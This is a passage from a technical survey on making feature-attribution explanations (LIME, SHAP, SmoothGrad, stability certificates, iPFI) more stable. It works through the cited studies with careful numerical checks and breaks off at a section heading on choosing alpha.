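LIME used 1,000 samples, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis, so the improvement comes with a higher sample limit. The limit is necessary because two equally important features would otherwise keep the procedure running forever. When S-LIME reaches the limit, it finishes without testing, so users should treat the last features as tied.

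These results measure only agreement between runs. Zhou and colleagues also tested S-LIME on an artificial function with known slopes. All runs ranked the features in the same order, but they do not report whether that order was correct. They expected $x_1$ to come before $x_2$, but the function's slopes at the test point are about 10.9 and 11.3, so $x_2$ should come first. They also warn that a linear model with a few features may describe a recurrent network poorly, however many samples it uses.

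Covert and Lee recommend paired sampling to reduce the variance of Kernel SHAP's estimates without increasing the number of evaluations. Whenever the explainer draws a set of features, it also evaluates the set of all the others, so each feature is present in exactly half of the evaluations. They prove that this lowers the variance of their modified estimator under a technical condition, and they observed a similar reduction for the original estimator.

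Another approach is to report the remaining uncertainty. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) places a probability distribution over the coefficients of the local linear model. Its methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, return a credible interval for each attribution, a range that contains the value with a stated probability. For one defendant in the COMPAS criminal-justice data, the intervals overlapped after 100 samples, so the most important feature was unclear. After 2,000 samples, it was clearly being female.

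With the same samples and weights, the centre of the interval equals the ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP estimate, so the interval itself does not make the estimate steadier. It does show how much more work a stable answer would take. After a trial run of $S$ samples, the number still to draw is

$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted squared error of the linear fit, $\bar\pi$ the average weight of a sample, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but the formula treats it as the distance from the centre to one end. With $s^2 = 0.05$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$ and $S = 100$, a value of $W = 0.1$ requires 54 more samples. To get a full width of 0.1, one has to enter 0.05, which requires 515 more.

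BayesLIME separates uncertainty about the coefficients of its linear approximation from the error of that approximation. As the number of samples grows, the intervals around the coefficients shrink to zero width, but the error term settles at the mismatch between the approximation and the model. The intervals can therefore be narrow even when the approximation is poor, so a report should also show the error term.

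### Avoiding the random draw

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) replaces LIME's random copies with real training records. It groups the records by hierarchical clustering, finds the cluster containing the new case's nearest neighbour, and fits a linear regression to that cluster. Because none of these steps is random, DLIME gave the same explanation in all ten runs on each of three cases, one from each of three medical datasets. The average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) between LIME's explanations from different runs ranged from 9% to 58%.

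The zero was certain before the experiment, and Zafar and Khan did not measure fidelity. All their datasets had two clusters, so a "neighbourhood" could cover a large part of the population. The hepatitis data had only 80 usable patients, 64 of them for training, so each regression had an average of 32 patients from which to fit coefficients for up to 20 features. Such a regression depends heavily on which patients are in the dataset. New records can change the clusters, and therefore the explanation, even when the model stays the same.

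For decision trees, exact calculation removes the sampling of feature sets without changing the quantity that SHAP estimates. The best-known algorithm is TreeSHAP. Consider one leaf of a tree and one reference row. An input that mixes the applicant's values with the row's values reaches the leaf only if it takes certain features from the applicant and certain others from the row. Say there are $a$ features for which only the applicant's value passes the tests on the path to the leaf, and $b$ for which only the row's value does. If the leaf adds $v$ to the score, Shapley's rule gives

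$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,v \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,v$$

to each feature in the first and second group respectively. A leaf that adds 0.6 for high debt combined with missed payments gives 0.3 to each if the applicant has both and the reference row has neither. The attributions are the sums over all leaves and trees, averaged over the reference rows.

This calculation needs access to the model's internals and works only for trees. It also doesn't specify which reference rows to use, so two exact calculations with different random rows can disagree. Permanently storing one set of 100 rows hides that variation, just as a fixed seed does.

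### The size of the neighbourhood

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) presents two indices that help to show which settings make LIME unstable. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient and counts the pairs of runs whose intervals overlap. For one Italian loan applicant, ten repeats gave consistent explanations at one setting of the kernel width and penalty and inconsistent ones at another. The check took about 11 seconds on a laptop.

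A weakness of CSI is that it counts two runs as agreeing when their intervals overlap, even if their estimates have opposite signs. For example, a run with an estimate of 0.10 and an interval of −0.05 to 0.25 counts as agreeing with a run with an estimate of −0.10 and an interval of −0.25 to 0.05. Noisier runs are also more likely to count as agreeing, because their intervals are wider.

LIME can score poorly on VSI when the input has many features. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) tested models that predict the outcome of business processes and hospital treatments from event logs. They ran each explainer with ten seeds on ten cases from each of 22 datasets. With a neural network, LIME's VSI ranged from 0.28 to 0.96 and tended to be lower where the event sequences were longer. Kernel SHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets.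 On three others, which each had more than 300 types of event, its VSI was between 0.23 and 0.34.

Widening the kernel makes LIME more stable, because points that are further apart determine the slope of a line more precisely. But the line then has to cover more of the model's curvature, so it fits less well. OptiLIME lets the user set a minimum fit, for example an $R^2$ of 0.9, and searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. For two patients in a US health survey, the search took 123 and 147 seconds. The model appeared less linear around one of them, who needed a narrower kernel and got a less stable explanation. If the user accepts a lower $R^2$, repeated runs will agree better, but the explanation increasingly describes the model's average behaviour over a wide region.

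A narrower kernel improves the fit only if LIME's penalty does not dominate. Visani and colleagues recommend removing the penalty because the labels contain no noise. Tan and colleagues kept it and found that LIME's $R^2$ was near zero with narrow kernels.

GLIME reduces the randomness by drawing copies close to the case, so that none of them needs a weight. One version keeps each image region with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies at the default width of 0.25. But by this formula, the chance of losing a region at that width is about one in ten million. Almost all of the copies would then be identical to the original picture, and a regression on identical copies cannot separate the effects of different regions. The agreement between explanations at this setting may therefore be no better than that of an explainer that always gives the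 same answer. Another version adds Gaussian noise to the picture. It avoids this problem and was equally stable, but it explains the model's response to small changes rather than to missing regions.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, December 2025) introduces HF-LIME, which samples directly from a ball around the case and also replaces the straight line with a function made of connected straight pieces. The paper measures the root-mean-square error (RMSE) between the surrogate and the model at 50,000 points drawn around each case. Across five datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same sampling with a straight line, reduced the error by 47%, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the sampling. HF-LIME's error was on average 32% lower than LEMON's, although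 LEMON did slightly better in two of the 90 combinations.

The paper also reports better "stability", meaning that the error varies less from case to case, but it does not compare repeated runs. The low error does limit how much two surrogates can differ. If each has an RMSE of 0.01 over the neighbourhood, the root-mean-square difference between them is at most 0.02. Their attributions can still differ, because HF-LIME derives them from the coefficients of the pieces. A straight line with slope 1 can consist of two pieces with coefficients 1 and −1, and adding these would give an important feature an attribution of zero. HF-LIME's attributions therefore need a repeat-run test and a deletion test.

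### Estimating the noise floor

Some noise usually remains whichever method an operator uses to reduce it, and the operator can measure it by repeating the explanation. With $R$ runs on the same case and model, the differences $|\phi_i^{(r)} - \phi_i^{(s)}|$ for all pairs of runs $r$ and $s$ form the noise floor for feature $i$. The median describes a typical difference, but half of all differences caused by noise alone exceed it, so the 95th percentile is a better threshold for judging a single change. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the median is about $0.95\sigma$ and the 95th percentile about $2.8\sigma$. In the linear lending example, the debt attribution of 1.2 had a standard deviation of 0.06, which gives a median of about 0.06 and a 95th percentile of about 0.17. A later value of 1.3 could easily be noise, because the change of 0.1 is below the 95th percentile.

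*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, November 2026) shows how the floor changes the interpretation of an experiment. Patel trained a random forest on census data to predict high income, then kept the model fixed while replacing each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. There were 3, 5 or 10 bands, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. Patel used SHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people each time. To estimate the floor, Patel repeated the explanations for the original ages, three times for SHAP and five for LIME. The age attribution typically differed between repeats by 0.00036 for SHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. The table shows the median change after banding and its ratio to the floor.

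| Age bands | SHAP change | Ratio to floor | LIME change | Ratio to floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

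SHAP's changes exceeded its floor in all six conditions, and LIME's exceeded its floor in two. When Patel expressed attributions as shares of the total, LIME's changes remained above the floor in only the first of those two conditions.

A ratio below 1 can still reflect a real effect of banding, because the explanations before and after banding used the same seed, which cancelled much of their noise, while the floor compares different seeds. With five or more bands, someone comparing two ordinary LIME runs could not see the effect, but someone who can rerun both versions with a common seed can detect much smaller changes. The floor also covers only the draws that vary between repeats. In this study, the seeds determine which feature sets SHAP samples, and redrawing its 40 reference rows as well would probably raise the floor.

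Patel proves that banding has exactly the same effect on Kernel SHAP as giving the unchanged model a rounded age and a reference sample with rounded ages. SHAP's larger response is therefore not necessarily a fault, because the explanation changed in response to different model inputs. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but depending on the condition, 45% to 94% had a large change in SHAP's age attribution while their class stayed the same. The median overlap of the top three features stayed at 1, so a user who reads only those three would usually have noticed no change. With three equal-width bands, however, age's rank moved by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP and 62% under LIME.

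None of SHAP's 3,240 explanations had a reconstruction error above $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, which is computer rounding error. Reconstruction error measures how far an explanation departs from local accuracy, which Kernel SHAP enforces in every run, whichever feature sets it draws. For a score of 1.6 and a base value of zero, the attributions (1.2, 0.4), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.4, 1.2) all have zero error. An explainer that switched among them would pass the check every time, even as it changed the main reason it gave for the applicant's refusal.

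## Smoothing explanations across similar inputs

An explainer with no randomness can still give very different explanations for two nearly identical inputs, because the model's gradient may change sharply between them. Smoothing replaces the explanation at one point with an average of the explanations at nearby points. This average changes less between similar inputs, but it describes the model's behaviour across a region instead of at the input itself.

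### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved a photograph in tiny steps towards a copy that looks the same to a person. The network classified every picture on the way correctly, but its partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. They took this as a sign that a local average is more meaningful than the gradient at one exact point. Their method has three steps:

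1. Make $n$ copies of the input and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of each copy.
2. Compute the model's input gradient at each copy.
3. Average the gradients, feature by feature.

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x+z_i), \qquad z_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

For photographs, noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best results, though the ideal level differed between pictures. Using more than 50 noisy copies hardly changed the maps. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, for instance by whether the highlights lay on the object, so their experiments do not show that the smoothed maps describe the network better.

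The noise can also push the copies outside the range of valid inputs. A black pixel has the lowest possible value, so half of all noise draws take it below that range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that the resulting "inherent noise" makes up as much as 12.6% of SmoothGrad maps. Adding noise to a lender's data could similarly create an applicant with a negative number of missed payments.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features, give the same explanation on average when they use the same Gaussian noise. If the noise is independent across features, the value for feature $i$ is the covariance between the model's output and that feature's noise, divided by the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The covariance requires only model outputs, not the gradients that SmoothGrad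 needs, so an operator can also compute it for decision trees, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

If passing the decision tree's split at a debt ratio of 40% adds 0.5 to the risk score, then with $\sigma$ equal to two percentage points, applicants at 39.9% and 40.1% both get a slope of about 0.10 per point. This slope shows that debt matters in this region, but not that the two applicants fall on opposite sides of the split.

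### The example of |x|

The function $f(x) = |x|$ has a gradient of −1 below zero and 1 above it. At $x = -0.1$ and $x = 0.1$ the outputs are equal, yet the gradients differ by 2. With Gaussian noise, the average gradient is the probability that a noisy copy lands above zero minus the probability that it lands below:

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x+z)] = 2\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma = 0.5$ this gives about −0.16 and 0.16, so the jump between the two points falls from 2 to 0.32. Neither value is the model's slope there. They are the slopes of a different function, the average of $|x+z|$, which has a rounded bottom at 0.40 where $|x|$ has a sharp corner at 0.

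Whether the smoothed value is less faithful depends on which changes the explanation has to predict. The table shows infidelity, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual change in output, for moves of 0.05 and 1 in either direction from $x = 0.1$.

| $\sigma$ | Explanation at 0.1 | Jump from −0.1 to 0.1 | Infidelity, moves of 0.05 | Infidelity, moves of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.62 |
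| 0.1 | 0.68 | 1.37 | 0.0003 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.0018 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.0023 | 0.81 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.82 |

For small moves, the plain gradient is exact and smoothing only makes the explanation worse. For large moves, smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ halves the infidelity. A move of 1 in either direction raises the output, so no single slope can predict both changes, and a slope near zero gives the smallest error. But an explanation that is always zero does almost as well, so nearly all of the improvement comes from shrinking the slope rather than from new information about the model.

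The reduced jump illustrates a general guarantee. If the length of a model's gradient never exceeds $L$, the exact SmoothGrad explanations of two inputs at distance $d$ differ by at most about $0.8\,Ld/\sigma$. For $|x|$, with $L = 1$ and $d = 0.2$, the limit is 0.32, which the example just reaches.

In practice, SmoothGrad estimates the average from randomly perturbed copies of the input, which adds sampling error. With 50 copies, the explanation at $x = 0.1$ has a standard error of 0.14, and about one run in ten gives it the wrong sign. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes nearly 10,000 copies. Fifty copies may be enough for an explanation shown as an image to look stable, but they are too few when a lender quotes the number to an applicant.

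### Smoother models

An operator can also change the model, so that its plain gradient varies less. Many image networks use an activation function called ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and therefore has a corner at zero. SoftPlus rounds off the corner:

$$\text{SoftPlus}(x) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta x})$$

A smaller $\beta$ makes softplus smoother. Since $|x|$ is the sum of $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, it can be smoothed by replacing both ReLUs with softplus. With $\beta = 3.2$, the slope at 0.1 is 0.16, as with SmoothGrad at $\sigma = 0.5$, but here it is the true slope of the smoothed model. The output at zero also rises from 0 to 0.43. The explanation is faithful to the smoothed model rather than the original, so the operator has to check that the smoothed model still predicts well.

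Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained image networks with both activations. They measure how grainy a map is by its "expected frequency", which is higher when the map has more fine detail. The difference in expected frequency between a smoothed map and the plain gradient serves as an estimate of the "explanation gap", the distance between the explanation and the original model. On Imagenette, a small image dataset, the results (multiplied by 10,000) were:

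| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Estimated gap of SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| SoftPlus, $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |

The SoftPlus network's plain gradient, which has no gap by definition, was smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a preset accuracy for each dataset, so the comparison does not show how accurate either network would be after full training. The estimated gap also doesn't depend on where the highlights are. If an explainer shifted a whole map sideways, away from the object, the expected frequency would stay the same, so the estimated gap would be zero.

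Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the graininess came from meaningless local fluctuations. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that it reflects the network's reliance on fine detail, sometimes on individual pixels. If so, SmoothGrad removes accurate information about the model, even if no user wants to see it.

Adversarial training is another way to obtain a smoother model. During training, the developer alters each input within a small radius to increase the model's error as much as possible. Yeh and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting loss that depends on the gradient's size and rate of change, which suggests that this training favours small, slowly varying gradients. For a network that reads handwritten digits, adversarial training lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity (the largest change in the explanation within a fixed radius) from 2.32 to 0.21, and its infidelity from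 2.42 to 0.36.

The drop in infidelity is weaker evidence than it looks, because infidelity is measured in squared units of the model's output. If the model responds less to every change in its input, infidelity falls even when the explanation is no better. Infidelity also fell by a similar factor, from 0.46 to 0.06, for the explanation designed to minimise it in this test, which suggests that much of the drop comes from the model responding less.

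A user who reads only the leading features needs a stable ranking more than a stable gradient. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, criticise defences that limit the distance between attributions when stability is judged by top-k overlap. They define "explanation thickness", which measures how stable the ranking of the top features is, and train the model to increase it. A simpler method is to add noise to the training data. Smilkov and colleagues found that this also reduced noise in the gradient maps, and that combining it with SmoothGrad worked best.

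### What the certificates guarantee

Some methods come with a proof of a different kind of stability. They keep the features marked as important, for example the top 25% by SHAP value, and mask the rest by setting them to zero. The explanation is stable if revealing more features does not change the predicted class. The proof does not compare the explanations of two similar inputs.

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) shows why this matters with a photograph of a goldfish. A network still classified the image as a goldfish from the top 25% of the picture, but revealing one more patch changed the prediction to "axolotl".

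Their method, multiplicative smoothing (MuS), runs the model on many copies of the input in which each feature survives with probability $\lambda$, and averages the class probabilities. A newly revealed feature appears in only a share $\lambda$ of the copies, so it can move the average probability of any class by at most $\lambda$. If the two leading classes have average probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, revealing $r$ features reduces the lead by at most $2\lambda r$. The radius of the guarantee is therefore

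$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.25$, the radius is 1.4, so adding any one feature cannot change the class, but adding two might. Since the difference between the two probabilities cannot exceed 1, the radius cannot exceed $1/(2\lambda)$, which is two features at $\lambda = 0.25$ and one at $\lambda = 0.5$.

The formula gives two guarantees. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ come from the masked input, it covers adding up to $r$ features to the explanation. If they come from the full input, it covers removing up to $r$ unmarked features from that input. Both guarantees hold with certainty for every choice of features within the radius. Xue and colleagues structure the masks so that they can compute the average exactly with 64 runs of the model.

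However, the guarantee applies to the averaged model, not the original one, so the operator has to deploy the averaged model. At $\lambda = 0.25$, each run uses only about a quarter of the features. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces accuracy, more for ResNet50, an older image network, than for transformers. The radius is probably too cautious. When Xue and colleagues used 250 images to search for added features that would change the class, the explanations often withstood additions of up to half the picture, although a better search might have found failures with smaller additions.

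*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) replaces the all-or-nothing guarantee with a stability rate, the share of sets of up to $r$ additional features that leave the predicted class unchanged. Its Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) draws such sets at random, runs the original model on each and counts how often the class stays the same.

| Certificate | Model covered | Guarantee | Limit or cost |
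|---|---|---|---|
| MuS | Averaged | No set of up to $r$ added features changes the class | $r \le 1/(2\lambda)$ |
| SCA, stability rate | Original | The true rate is within $\epsilon$ of the estimate, with probability $1-\delta$ | $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$ samples |
| SCA, when every sample keeps the class | Original | At most a share $\epsilon$ of sets change the class, with confidence $1-\delta$ | $\ln\delta/\ln(1-\epsilon)$ samples |

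SCA works at any radius, and the number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of features. Estimating the rate to within 0.05 with 95% probability takes 738 samples. If none of 299 samples changes the predicted class, the operator can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the sets would change it.

The last result allows exceptions, although Jin and colleagues present it as a certificate of "hard" stability. In their image tests, the explanation contained 49 of each picture's 196 patches. There are 529,544 ways to add up to three of the others, so a 1% exception rate means that about 5,300 sets may still change the class. Random sets also consist mostly of unimportant features, so a high stability rate over them is weak evidence of how one decisive document would affect a lender's model if the lender obtained it later.

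Both methods also need a separate check that the marked features alone produce the original prediction. Jin and colleagues compare the class after each addition with the class of the masked input. If masking turns a refusal into an approval, and further additions don't change it, the explanation gets a perfect score even though it explains an approval and the original decision was a refusal. Xue and colleagues treat agreement with the prediction on the full input as a separate property, which they call consistency.

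For image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based explanations, and all of them did better than a random selection. For a language model, the methods hardly differed. Jin and colleagues also found that mild averaging, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. In theory, averaging multiplies the gap between 1 and a lower bound on the rate by $\lambda$, so a bound of 0.8 becomes 0.9 at $\lambda = 0.5$.

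### Does stability cost fidelity?

Yeh and colleagues argue that smoothing can make an explanation both more stable and more faithful, while others prove a trade-off between the two. The results look contradictory mainly because the researchers define "fidelity" differently.

The case for a joint improvement starts from explanations that change much more than the model does. For $|x|$ and a move of 1 to the left, the gradients at −0.1 and 0.1 predict changes in output that differ by 2. The actual changes, increases of 1 and 0.8, differ by only 0.2. At one of the two points, the prediction must therefore be wrong by at least 0.9. Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, and then give a condition under which smoothing helps:

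$$\text{INFD}(\text{smoothed}) \le \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \text{average INFD of the original nearby}$$

$C_1$ is small if the model's response to a perturbation varies little across the neighbourhood relative to the size of the explanation's errors. $C_2$ is small if the errors of neighbouring explanations go in opposite directions, so that averaging cancels them. The smoothed explanation is guaranteed to have a lower error than the neighbouring explanations have on average if the fraction is below 1. With $C_1 = 0.04$, for example, this requires $C_2$ to be below 0.6. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, but the denominator is positive only when $C_1$ is below 1/4.

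The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For $|x|$ with $\sigma = 0.5$ and moves of 1, $C_1$ is about 0.22 and $C_2$ is about 0.45 at $x = 0.1$ alone. The fraction is then above 7, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even though smoothing halves the infidelity at that point.

Yeh and colleagues also construct a function of two features, $a$ and $b$, for which smoothing improves the explanation by doing more than shrinking it. The function responds to only one feature at a time, and switches to the other each time $a - b$ changes by one. At (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), which implies that $b$ has no effect, but raising $b$ by 4 raises the output by 2. Smoothing the gradient over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which predicts this change correctly.

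In their experiments, SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity on handwritten digits from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They rescaled all explanations before taking both measurements, so a reduction in the explanations' size alone cannot account for the improvement. The benefit was smaller on the other datasets. On ImageNet photographs, sensitivity halved but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, infidelity fell by an eighth while sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

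In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) define the fidelity error as the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient, so the plain gradient has zero error and smoothing can never improve on it. They prove that the error is at most proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ input features. This bound requires a gradient that changes smoothly. For $|x|$, the error just beside zero is close to 1 however small $\sigma$ is. They also use "stability" in a different sense, for how much the map changes when the training data change. They suggest that someone debugging a single misclassification should favour fidelity, while a scientist looking for patterns in the data should favour stability.

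Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model gives robust explanations for free. For other models, smoothing with a kernel makes explanations strictly more robust but may make them less faithful, and they prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. Their result is compatible with low levels of smoothing improving faithfulness, because they show only that smoothing can reduce it, not that every amount does. The measurements by Mehrpanah and colleagues fit the "free" case, since SmoothGrad changed the expected frequency only from 0.222 to 0.221 on a pretrained vision transformer.

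SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a line from a reference input to the case, have a different kind of limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the class of possible models is rich enough, any attribution from a complete and linear method is compatible with any model behaviour near the case. Completeness is called local accuracy in SHAP, and linearity means that the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their attributions.

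The functions $|x|$ and $|x-0.2|$ illustrate this. At $x = 0.1$ both equal 0.1, and over a reference sample of −1 and 1 both average 1, so both get a SHAP value of −0.9. Yet a small increase in $x$ raises the first and lowers the second, so someone who has only the SHAP value can only guess whether to advise increasing $x$. Averaging the SHAP values over Gaussian noise does not help, because the averages are also equal. SmoothGrad is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, and it gives the two functions different values, 0.16 and −0.16.

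The theorem is also consistent with the work of Yeh and colleagues. It rules out inferring local behaviour from a complete and linear attribution, stable or not, while they ask how well an explanation predicts the response to chosen perturbations. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, because attributions for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features.

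The conflict proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* arises between equally good models, so smoothing explanations across similar inputs does not remove it.

### Choosing the amount of smoothing

Yeh and colleagues varied SmoothGrad's smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on handwritten digits. Sensitivity fell as the radius grew, while infidelity first fell and then gradually rose. An operator can plot the same two measures for another model:

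1. Decide which changes the explanation should predict, and draw the perturbations for infidelity accordingly. Advice about paying off a little debt calls for small changes, and a comparison with the average applicant for large ones.
2. Set aside two groups of cases that played no part in training. On the first, compute infidelity and max-sensitivity for several values of $\sigma$, including zero. Keep the radius for max-sensitivity fixed, and rescale the explanations so that shrinking them does not count as stability.
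3. Plot one point for each $\sigma$, with sensitivity on one axis and infidelity on the other. Discard any $\sigma$ if another value does better on both. From the rest, choose the smallest that makes the explanations stable enough for their use.
4. Repeat the measurement on the second group, with a constant explanation for comparison.

In the table for $|x|$, an operator concerned with moves of 1 would discard $\sigma = 0.1$, because $\sigma = 0.5$ gives both a smaller jump and a lower infidelity. For moves of 0.05, every reduction in the jump also reduces fidelity, so the operator can't rule out any value and has to decide how much fidelity to give up. *Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties* (2024) proposes making this decision explicit by stating the desired balance as an objective and computing the explanation that best meets it.

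Features in a lender's data have different units, so $\sigma$ should be proportional to each feature's spread. The copies should stay within valid values, and there must be enough of them to keep the sampling noise well below the differences between the points on the plot. Cases close to a decision threshold should have a separate plot, because smoothing changes their explanations most and an average over all applicants can hide the loss.

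## Updating feature importance on a data stream

Smoothing averages a fixed model's explanations across similar inputs. When a model keeps learning, an operator can also average its explanations over time. *Explainability and Interpretability in Concept and Data Drift* (Pelosi, Cacciagrano and Piangerelli, 2025) defines a data stream as an ordered, potentially endless sequence of data points that a system can process only once, as they arrive. A lender's stream could be its loans, in the order it learns whether the borrowers repaid.

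Two methods, iPFI and iSAGE, keep a running estimate of feature importance and adjust it slightly with each new loan, which avoids having to store the old cases and rerun the model on all of them. Both can show that the lender's model has come to depend on missed payments, but they cannot explain why it refused a particular applicant.

### How iPFI updates its estimate

Permutation feature importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, is the rise in a model's error when someone shuffles the values of one feature among the cases. Shuffling requires the whole dataset at once. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, approximate it one case at a time. They store a small set of earlier cases, called the reservoir, and take four steps for each new case $x_t$ with outcome $y_t$:

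1. For each feature, pick a random case from the reservoir and copy its value of that feature into the new case. Call the altered case $\tilde x_t$.
2. Compute how much the alteration raises the error of the current model $h_t$: $\lambda_t = |h_t(\tilde x_t) - y_t| - |h_t(x_t) - y_t|$.
3. Mix this difference into the feature's running estimate with weight $\alpha$: $\hat\phi_t = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\phi_{t-1} + \alpha\,\lambda_t$.
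4. Update the reservoir with the new case, and only then let the model learn from it.

Suppose the lender's model gave a borrower a 0.7 probability of default, and the borrower defaulted. With $y_t = 1$, the error is 0.3. When the borrower's debt is replaced with another borrower's, the model returns 0.4, so the error is 0.6 and $\lambda_t = 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$. If the running estimate for debt was 0.100 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the new estimate is $0.99 \times 0.100 + 0.01 \times 0.3 = 0.102$. A single difference can be zero or negative even for an important feature, so importance has to be judged from the average.

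The calculation needs the true outcome of each case. A lender may wait months to learn that outcome, and never learns it for applicants it refused, so the estimate describes how the model handles loans accepted some time ago.

Because iPFI measures error, its estimate can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose a fixed model predicts default whenever debt is high, and half of all borrowers have high debt. If high debt always leads to default and low debt never does, the model makes no errors. Replacing the debt values makes it wrong half the time, so debt has an importance of 0.5. If concept drift then causes half of borrowers to default regardless of debt, the model is wrong half the time with or without the real debt values, and the importance falls to zero. The fall shows that debt no longer helps predict default, even though the model still bases every prediction on it.

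### Bias and variance

Fumagalli and colleagues prove how far the running estimate can be from the true importance $\phi$, but only for a population that does not drift. If the model is fixed too and the estimate starts at zero, then after $n$ cases it is on average too low by

$$\phi - \mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_t] = (1-\alpha)^n\,\phi$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, the estimate averages only 63% of the true importance after 1,000 cases. Dividing it by $1-(1-\alpha)^n$ removes this bias. The paper's definition instead starts the estimate at the first $\lambda$, which also avoids the bias, but the first $\lambda$ still makes up 37% of the total weight after 1,000 cases.

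The variance falls with $\alpha$. If the values of $\lambda_t$ are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the running estimate settles at

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

because the squared weights add up to $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. In practice the values are not quite independent, since several of them can use the same reservoir case. The theorem for a fixed model allows for this. It gives a variance of order $-\alpha \log \alpha$ if every past case is equally likely to serve as the reference, and of order $\alpha + 1/L$ for a reservoir of $L$ cases that favours recent ones.

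Two further theorems cover models that change. If the current model's outputs differ from those of every earlier model by at most $\delta$ on average for real cases, and by at most $\delta_S$ for altered ones, the bias is at most $\delta + \delta_S$ plus a term that shrinks to zero over time. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\delta_S = 0.08$, the bound approaches 0.13. This is more than the importance of debt in the lending example, so the bound would not establish that debt matters. The real bias is often smaller, because models from long ago have almost no weight in the estimate. The variance result still holds if the variability of $\lambda_t$ stays bounded.

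Even these two theorems assume that all cases come independently from one distribution, so they suit a model that is still learning a stable task. The evidence for iPFI under concept drift comes from experiments.

### Choosing alpha

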